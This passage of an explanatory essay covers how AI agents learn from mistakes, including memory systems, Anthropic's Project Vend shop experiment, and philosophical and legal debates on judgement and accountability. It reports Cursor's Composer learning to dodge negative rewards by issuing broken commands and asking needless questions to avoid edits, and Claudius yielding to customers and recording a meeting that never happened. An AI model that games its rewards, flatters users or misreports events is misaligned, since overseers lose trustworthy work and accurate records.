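Developers could try to correct the weights after every mistake. One risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new loses some of what it learned before. This happens because the same weights contribute to many different responses.

Suppose a very small network rates the danger to a baby from two signs, each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

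danger = w₁ × falling temperature + w₂ × blotchy skin

The network has learned to rate babies with both signs 10, meaning serious danger, and both of its weights are 5. Developers then train it on a ward with draughty incubators, where temperatures often fall harmlessly and no baby has blotchy skin. A falling temperature alone should now score 0, so training reduces w₁ to 0. It leaves w₂ at 5 because w₂ doesn't affect any score on this ward.

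The network now rates babies on the new ward correctly, but it rates a baby with both signs at 0 + 5 = 5, half the correct figure. None of the new cases contradicted what it had learned from the old ones. Weights of 0 and 10 would have given correct ratings on both wards, and training would have found them if developers had mixed old cases with the new ones.

Mixing in old cases is a common remedy, but developers have to keep the old data and train on it again. They can also limit how far the weights move, which slows new learning, as it did in the digit network with the fixed learning rate. In a model with billions of weights, nobody can list everything a correction might affect, so developers have to retest the model afterwards.

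### Lessons from failed attempts

Notes avoid this problem because they don't change the weights. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes notes about failures as well as successes. After each task, a language model reads the record of the attempt, judges whether it succeeded, and writes several short lessons. When a new task arrives, software finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

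On 684 web-browsing tasks, a memory of lessons from successes and failures raised the success rates of three models by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points, from starting points between 40% and 47%. On the shopping tasks, one model succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

The judging model correctly assessed only 73% of attempts. *ReasoningBank*'s design gives the judge no access to the true result, and neither does the version tested in *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), so an agent can store a failure as a success. These errors did little harm in the original experiments, where success rates were similar whether the judge was right 70% or 90% of the time.

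Later tests were less encouraging. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated the web-browsing test three times with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. ReasoningBank improved its success rate by 1.5 points, which could have been chance. The tasks happened to run roughly from easy to hard, and when the researchers shuffled them, the agent did 4.5 points worse with memory than without it. Some of its lessons recommended programming interfaces, which it couldn't use because it had only a browser. The researchers had told the system the true result of each attempt, so errors in judging success did not cause the drop.

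Memory also uses computing time that an agent could spend on the task itself. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) gave an agent without memory 15 steps per task instead of 10. This agent beat the memory system ReasoningBank on web browsing with all three models they tried, and tied with it on office software. With Gemini 3 Flash, the web browsing scores were 44.8% and 39.3%. The agent without memory also received a tidied version of each web page, which may explain part of its advantage.

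A 2026 system called WikiTrace did much better than ReasoningBank in its developers' own tests. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) first examined 355 cases in which an agent with some form of memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. Another model attributed 52% of these failures to a stored lesson that the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. As in reward training, a verdict on the whole attempt doesn't identify the step that went wrong, so the lesson has to be based on a guess about which step it was.

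WikiTrace therefore links each lesson to a diagnosis and a complete record of the attempt it came from. The agent is instructed to look up both when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. The developers tested it on household and science simulations, a Minecraft crafting game, everyday apps and customer service.

| Memory | Average score over eight sets of tasks |
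|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without the records | 87.0 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 |

The gain was largest in the crafting game, where success on unfamiliar items rose from 56% to 81%, and smallest in customer service, where it rose from 87% to 88%. Notes presumably help most when a task has unusual rules that the model could not have learned in pretraining.

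In the crafting and science tests, agents learned more from failed attempts than from successful ones, unlike the heart surgeons learning from their own operations. But lessons from failures were also riskier. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failure wrongly ruled out a procedure that works. An agent that had only the lessons followed it and failed, a written version of the hot stove effect. The agent with the full records saw that the procedure had worked in an earlier attempt, and used it.

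However, WikiTrace's developers built the memory in advance from around 50 practice attempts per benchmark, with true results, and then froze it, so the agents did not learn as they worked. They also put every lesson into the agent's first message, which would not be possible with a very large memory.

### A shop that lost money

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with real money it could lose. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, named Claudius, was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. It had a tool for keeping notes because the full history would not have fitted in its context window.

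The shop lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also gave discounts to people who argued for them and gave away some items, including a cube. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

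An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic concludes that Claudius did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

Claudius may have failed to save the decision, failed to look it up, or read it and given in to the next customer anyway. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, better memory alone might not have helped, because any note would have had to overcome a tendency in the weights. The notes were also not always accurate. After an episode in which Claudius claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened.

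Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025). By then the shop used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius could always see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers this required check one of the most effective changes, and compares such procedures to the institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes.

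Anthropic made these changes together, and its staff had also grown tired of haggling, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. But the company had not trained a model specifically to run a shop. The people who watched the first shop lose money built what they learned into the software and instructions.

Anthropic also tried to put Claudius under pressure by adding a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as a chief executive who set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the entire price. Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Seymour.

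### What companies have deployed

By late 2026, AI companies were selling agents that keep external notes. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots, launched that September, which keep context across projects, and Meta's Muse, which remembers details about its user. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store that logs which session each memory came from and lets developers restore an earlier version. It also reports that the Japanese company Rakuten cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, but this figure is Rakuten's own claim, published by Anthropic, and does not come from an independent test.

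A newer Anthropic feature, called dreaming, reviews the notes themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported its launch in May. Dreaming reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new memory without duplicates or outdated entries and leaves the old one intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. It also looks for patterns that a single agent would miss, such as recurring mistakes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls the feature a research preview and says developers can approve changes before they take effect.

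Some companies also update a model's weights based on how people use it. Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its Composer model on how real users respond to it and can release a new version every five hours. In a live test described by Daily Dose of Data Science, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These small improvements reflect reactions that a company can measure quickly. A fault that appears six months later would be much harder to trace to the edit that caused it.

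Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. According to daily.dev, it produced broken commands to escape negative rewards and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. It learned to ask these questions because edits it did not make could not lower its reward.

Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells a similar service to other businesses. Its platform collects feedback from a customer's applications and uses it to retrain an openly available model. Harvey, for example, uses the platform to train models on the finer points of analysing contracts.

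Sutskever's plan for Safe Superintelligence is more ambitious, but so far it is only an aim. He told Patel that he imagines releasing something like a very able 15-year-old, which would learn to be a doctor or a programmer through trial and error at work. Patel added that copies could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do.

### Who does the learning

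After Claudius lost money on tungsten cubes, the people running the shop changed its software, and later versions of Claudius benefited. The losses did not change the weights or context windows of the other copies of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that were answering questions elsewhere that month. Future models' training data may include accounts of the episode, since Anthropic published it.

A profession can also learn from one member's error. Patel attributes the fall in aircraft crashes per mile largely to people noticing failures in use and correcting them. Investigators study a crash, airlines change a checklist, and other pilots fly differently. Much the same happened in Project Vend, where Anthropic's staff studied the failures and introduced new procedures.

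The comparison is weaker for the individual who made the mistake. A pilot remembers a near miss even after moving to another airline, whereas an AI agent's notes usually stay with the customer whose software saved them. Rakuten keeps its agents' memories within its own workspace, so a copy of the same model at another company learns nothing from a mistake made there. Such barriers protect confidential information.

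All copies of a model can receive a correction at once, whereas pilots have to read a new checklist and remember to use it. But until the correction arrives, every copy has the same fault. If a fault makes an agent cancel the wrong booking once in 10,000 requests, and its copies handle a million requests a day, they will make about 100 wrong cancellations a day until somebody fixes it. A surgeon's bad habit, by contrast, harms only that surgeon's patients, and a colleague who trained elsewhere may notice it.

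Seymour Cash was a poor substitute for such a colleague, because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that the United States had banned such contracts in 1958.

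## Whether judgement requires someone who can be harmed or held to account

If Claudius had signed the onion contract, Anthropic would have had to deal with the legal consequences. Some philosophers think that a system in this position cannot judge at all, because its decisions have no good or bad consequences for the system itself. Other writers object instead that nobody can hold such a system responsible.

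### Computers that don't give a damn

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". His paper, *Understanding Natural Language*, asked what a reader needs in order to understand a text. Part of the answer is common sense. A reader told that someone left a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet" knows that the coat was wet, not the bathtub. But Haugeland thought that to understand many texts, a reader also needs a self that can be hurt.

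Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* describe Haugeland's example of a woman whose tame rat followed her around a campus. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating the woman's embarrassment, and that this takes a sense of self.

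Haugeland's argument looks much weaker as a prediction about what machines could do with language than it did in 1979. A model that has read thousands of stories about embarrassing moments has plenty of evidence about which German word fits. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) defends Haugeland but accepts that current models seem to manage the other things Haugeland thought reading required, such as using common sense and following a plot. ChatGPT explained why the raincoat must be the wet item. Lemelin still denies that models understand what they read. He sees caring as a way of existing that changes what all the other skills are, not as an extra skill that engineers could add. In his view, a person's reading of the rat story and a model's handling of it are therefore different capacities that produce similar sentences.

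This defence undermines Haugeland's own reason for recommending language as a test of intelligence. He recommended it partly because it is clear whether a machine can use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. If a machine can pass and still understand nothing, the test can no longer support his claim or count against it.

### Smith's argument in steps

Brian Cantwell Smith based his distinction between reckoning and judgement on Haugeland's idea. In the summary of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Smith called judgement "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) writes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute to Smith after his death in 2025, that by "dispassionate" he meant a judge should be fair and open-minded but still care about the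 world. He called this a "dispassionate passion".

Smith wanted a system to question its categories as well as its beliefs. In Scientific American, he imagines a child who lets a catastrophe happen and then protests, "But I did everything you said!" People leave children with adults because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Linda made this kind of mistake with Melissa when she treated the falling temperature as a heating problem and didn't see that she needed to describe what she saw differently.

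Smith's argument can be set out like this:

1. To judge is to hold one's beliefs, and the categories behind them, answerable to how the world really is.
2. A system can do this only if the difference between getting the world right and getting it wrong matters to the system itself.
3. That difference can matter to a system only if the system is vulnerable, so that things can go well or badly for it.
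4. Present AI systems are not vulnerable in this way.
5. Therefore, present AI systems do not judge.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first premise is a demanding but reasonable account of good judgement. The second resembles the Dreyfus brothers' claim about how people become experts, and the way models fail gives it some support. Smith says that a system with judgement must be willing "to go to bat for the truth", whereas agents often undo correct work when a user falsely tells them they made a mistake. But an outside check prevented most of these reversals without giving the agents anything to lose.

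One of Haugeland's own examples raises a doubt about the third premise. He admired the scientist who gives up a theory when it stops working, even though a whole career rests on it. Lemelin quotes his question, "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" Having so much at stake makes the failure harder to admit, and other scientists with just as much to lose go on defending the theory until they retire. The scientist Haugeland admired differs from them in caring more about the truth than about the career, and it isn't obvious that only a vulnerable being could do that.

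### Things that matter to a living body

Other philosophers support the third premise with an argument from biology. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas observed that an organism, unlike a stone, must keep taking in new matter to survive. He concluded that an organism is concerned with its own existence, because that existence depends on what it does. Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) develops the idea with the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food because the bacterium needs it, not because of anything in the sugar's chemistry, and this need makes some places better than others for the bacterium.

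Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed that this account doesn't explain how an organism's situation can get better or worse while it lives, because self-maintenance only distinguishes being alive from being dead. He added that the organism must be able to detect that it is drifting towards the limits of survival and act before it reaches them. He also defined "precariousness" as the tendency of a living thing's processes towards its breakdown, which only the organisation of the whole holds back. Machines with artificial needs imitate the regulation but usually not the precariousness, because their programs stay intact whether or not those needs are met.

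In *Large Models of What*, Birhane and McGann (2024) apply this approach, which its supporters call enactive, to language models. They regard language as something people do together, always at some risk of misunderstanding, embarrassment or lost standing. Even small talk in a waiting room carries a little of this risk. But they write, "Nothing is risked by ChatGPT when it is prompted and generates text."

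Their main example is algospeak, the substitute vocabulary that people use to get past automatic filters on social media, such as "unalive" for dead and "accountants" for sex workers. People do this because they badly want to discuss these subjects, and others work out the meaning because they share the experience. Birhane and McGann accept that a model could swap words if prompted, but they think it unlikely to do so spontaneously to keep a suppressed conversation going.

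However, pressure in training can produce something similar, as when Cursor's Composer model learned ways around its penalties. Birhane and McGann could answer that Composer had nothing it wanted to say. That is probably true, but then the difference is one of motive, which the behaviour alone would not reveal. They also contrast models with people, who ask for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation. Models seldom did so when Birhane and McGann wrote, but the newest agents that Zhao and colleagues tested held back when they found two matching reservations, so at least that habit can develop in a system with no life to protect.

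The harder problem is explaining what survival has to do with judgement. A bacterium's life is precarious, but it cannot decide a lawsuit, so precariousness is not enough. It is also unclear why precariousness should be necessary, because much of what people care about has little to do with staying alive, as with Darlene, whose survival did not depend on Melissa's.

Enactive philosophers reply that skills and social relationships are precarious too. This makes the theory fit Darlene better, because she could have lost her standing as a nurse. But a shop also fails unless somebody keeps it going, and Claudius was running one, though badly. Enactive philosophers would presumably say that the shop mattered to Anthropic and not to Claudius. If so, looking after something precarious is not enough to make it matter to whoever looks after it, and they need to explain what else is required.

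The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related case about consciousness in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He thinks the brain's most basic function is to keep the body alive by predicting and correcting its internal state, and that emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside. A program can be moved from one computer to another, but Seth doubts that what a brain does can be separated in the same way from the living tissue that does it. A simulation of a brain may not be conscious, just as a simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

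Seth presents this as plausible, not proven. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so his argument allows that a system that feels nothing could make excellent decisions. If he is right, we have reason to doubt that language models feel anything, but that doesn't mean they will judge badly.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Pain, for example, is the state that injury usually causes and that makes an animal pull away, protect the wound and avoid the same danger later. Neurons fill this role in animals, but on this view something else could fill it in a machine.

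In Smith's coffee cup example, a functionalist would say, caring makes him distrust his eyes and search for the mistake until he finds it. If a machine had internal states that reliably did this, even in unfamiliar situations, the functionalist would say that the truth mattered to it.

A program that merely writes "I care about accuracy" would not meet this standard. An internal signal that tracks how a task is going, as Claude's "desperate" vector seems to, would meet it only if it also led to better decisions.

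Functionalists often compare minds to flight. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, although only birds flap their wings. Lemelin rejects this comparison for understanding, denying that a model's capacity is equivalent to a person's just because both perform the same function.

The two sides therefore disagree about the second premise, and specifically about what it means for something to matter to the system itself. Functionalists hold that a system meets this premise if it keeps checking itself against the world in the right way, and that anyone who also requires vulnerability must provide separate evidence for it. Lemelin holds that a system could do all this checking while nothing mattered to it. If so, the first premise has to require more than checking. Lemelin would say that it does, because judging means taking responsibility for one's view of the world. That makes the argument consistent,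 but "judgement" now means more than the ability to reach sound decisions. Someone choosing a system to read chest X-rays could accept the whole argument and still not know which system would miss fewer tumours.

### Thinking without senses

Some who hold that thinking depends on the body make a narrower claim, that a thinker must have been able to sense at some point. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, argues against this claim, and counts bodily senses such as interoception among the senses. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or mental images. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they could not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure of his own existence.

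Avicenna's man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers prefers to imagine an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. The description contains no obvious contradiction, and Chalmers holds that such a being is possible unless someone can give a reason why it isn't.

Chalmers considers several possible reasons. People might build all their concepts out of sensory experience, but this is much more plausible for "red" than for "two". All thinking might depend on the body, on action or on the thinker's surroundings. In each case, he finds good support for the claim that some thinking does, but little for the claim that all of it does. Scientists might also discover that human thinking has a hidden essence that involves the senses, so that a machine without senses would only be doing something similar,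 which he calls "schminking". Chalmers replies that a being that meets all the ordinary requirements for thinking is thinking. He adds that even if people refused to call this thinking, machines that schmink would be on a par with humans who think.

Chalmers takes judging as his standard example of thinking, but he means only accepting that something is so, such as that two plus two is four. Smith means far more by judgement. Chalmers also accepts that a pure thinker could think about fewer things than we can, and he does not claim that language models think. His argument does not show that a judge need not care, since a pure thinker might care a great deal about its proofs. So Smith could drop any requirement that a judge have senses and still require that it care.

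The point about schminking is also useful outside the debate over the senses. If a machine notices an infection in time, the patient has little reason to care whether philosophers call this judgement, but much more reason to care if the machine misses the infection and nobody is held accountable.

### Speech that costs the speaker nothing

In an essay published in The Atlantic on 15 February 2026, Deb Roy asks what it means to have "speech without a speaker". He concludes, in the passage that MIT News quotes, that the stakes that usually anchor speech "have nowhere to attach" with a language model.

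Suppose a doctor tells a patient a lump is harmless. She could lose patients or face a lawsuit if she is careless, which gives her a reason to take care and her patient a reason to believe her. A chatbot can write the same sentence without facing either consequence.

A good track record can partly replace the patient's reason for trust. Pilots rely on an altimeter, which has nothing to lose, because engineers have tested it. Roy's argument has more force for personal advice, such as whether to leave a marriage, because nobody records how such advice turns out. A friend who gives bad advice may lose the friendship, but a chatbot can give the same bad advice to thousands of people who never learn what happened to the others.

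In *Skin in the Game* (2018), the former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues that people who make decisions should share in the harm if things go wrong. One of his examples is Robert Rubin, who received more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis. When taxpayers rescued the bank, Rubin kept the money. Taleb also thinks that stakes remove incompetent people even when those people learn nothing from them. Dangerous pilots tend to die in crashes, so the pilots still flying tend to be better.

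The complaint about Rubin is mainly about fairness, and it would stand even if a larger personal loss would not have changed any of the bank's decisions. The point about pilots is about the quality of decisions, but it requires only that people who make bad decisions stop making them. A company can withdraw a faulty model without the model suffering. But the company has to notice the fault first, and bad advice in a private conversation is much harder to notice than a plane crash.

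### Judges who must have nothing to gain

Courts choose judges who have no stake in their cases, which suggests that having something to lose does not generally improve judgement. A federal judge in the United States must step aside if they knowingly have a financial interest, however small, in one of the parties. In international arbitration, where the parties choose private judges to settle a dispute, either side can challenge an arbitrator over justifiable doubts about impartiality or independence.

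A personal stake in a verdict can bias the person judging. During Prohibition, the mayor of an Ohio village tried Ed Tumey for possessing alcohol, convicted him and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 from the case, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. In 1927 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the mayor had a financial reason to convict.

The law also protects judges from being sued over their mistakes. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing or anyone to represent the girl. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the daughter could not sue him. The usual justification is that judges who feared lawsuits would decide cases to protect themselves.

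These rules are hard to reconcile with the view that whoever decides should always have something to lose by the outcome. They are not experimental evidence that disinterested judges decide better, though, and they exist partly so that people who lose a case will accept the result.

Supporters of that view can answer that a judge still has a reputation and a conscience. A higher court may overturn the ruling, colleagues may think less of the judge, and a judge who has sent an innocent person to prison may never get over it. This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim to say that judges should have nothing to gain from which side wins but something to lose by deciding badly. Smith can easily accept this revised claim, because his ideal judge is dispassionate about everything except getting the answer right, but it is harder to reconcile with Taleb's broader principle.

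Good decisions don't always improve the reputation of the person who makes them. The political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004) found that trial judges in Pennsylvania, who must periodically win a vote to keep their jobs, gave longer criminal sentences as the vote approached. The date of an election has no bearing on how serious a robbery was, so some defendants' sentences depended on the judge's career. Arbitrators face a similar temptation if they hope one of the parties will appoint them again.

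Conscience is more closely tied to the quality of the decision. It can make a judge reread the file, but the judge can't learn from it how the decision turned out. A judge seldom finds out for certain that a defendant who went free was guilty. This may be part of why court judges did poorly in Shanteau's comparison of professions, although many of them presumably cared about their work.

### When having to answer for a decision helps

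In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to somebody else. They concluded that this expectation makes people more careful and self-critical only if they know about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how people decided than with the result, and entitled to ask for their reasons.

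Tetlock showed in 1983 that it matters when people learn they will be held to account. People who read evidence from a murder case usually gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who found out only after reading the evidence made it just as other people did, probably because they had already formed an impression.

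The audience matters because people try to please it. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people who knew the political views of the person they would answer to shifted their stated opinions toward those views. Those who didn't know the person's views thought about the issues in a more complex way. The sycophantic language models described earlier have a similar fault, since the user has usually revealed an opinion before the model answers.

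Judging people by results can also make them worse at cutting their losses. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) asked people to decide how much more to invest in a product that had disappointed. People who expected to be evaluated on how they made the decision invested less than people who expected to be evaluated on its outcome. The second group had more reason to hope that the product would recover and prove them right.

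Accountability can make people's judgement worse even when it makes them try harder. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from useful information, such as how many hours they studied, mixed with irrelevant details about their lives. The irrelevant details distorted the predictions of people who were held accountable more than the predictions of people who were not. The accountable people apparently felt they ought to use everything they had been told.

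None of these experiments involved a machine, and a model that reads a threat is not accountable in the way their participants were. But developers can create some of the same conditions through procedure. Anthropic enforced a good decision process when it required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. The sales targets Seymour Cash set for Claudius concerned results, and refunds tripled while they were in force. Anthropic changed several things in the shop at once, so this is only an illustration, but it fits what Lerner and Tetlock found in people.

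### Who answers for a machine

A company can also be held to account for what its machine does. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could claim the reduction after his trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It later argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

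Roy looks for a continuous agent whose future can be made worse, and the airline was one in this case. It also makes sense to hold the airline responsible because, as Birhane and McGann emphasise, the values in a model's output come from the people who build and deploy it. But how much care a company takes will depend on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

Take the fault described earlier, which led to 100 wrong cancellations a day, and suppose that each one costs a passenger £300. The total harm is

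100 × £300 = £30,000 a day

A company that had to compensate everyone would save money by paying for any complete fix that cost less than this. If only one passenger in ten makes a claim, the company pays

10 × £300 = £3,000 a day

and a fix that costs £5,000 a day is no longer worth buying from its point of view, although it would save passengers six times as much. Regulators can narrow this gap with fines, or by requiring certain checks whatever they cost.

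Responsibility can also fall mainly on a person who controlled only part of what happened. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame, but she had not designed the software, which failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

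Even when the right company pays, the person harmed may want to know why the machine decided as it did. The company can investigate, but the model's written reasoning may not reveal the cause, as the steering experiments on Claude showed. An apology from the model is worth less than one from a person, because a person who apologises takes on an obligation to behave differently, while the model may begin its next conversation with no record of the apology. Somebody at the company has to promise that the system will behave differently, and then change it.

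Liability also influences a company before or after the decision, not during it. Darlene had a reason to wake the physician at the moment she saw Melissa. A company has to anticipate such moments and build the necessary caution into its system, but, as Smith's example of the child illustrates, it can't anticipate all of them. The company could have a person approve any irreversible action. That person needs enough time and information to disagree, and the authority to stop the system.
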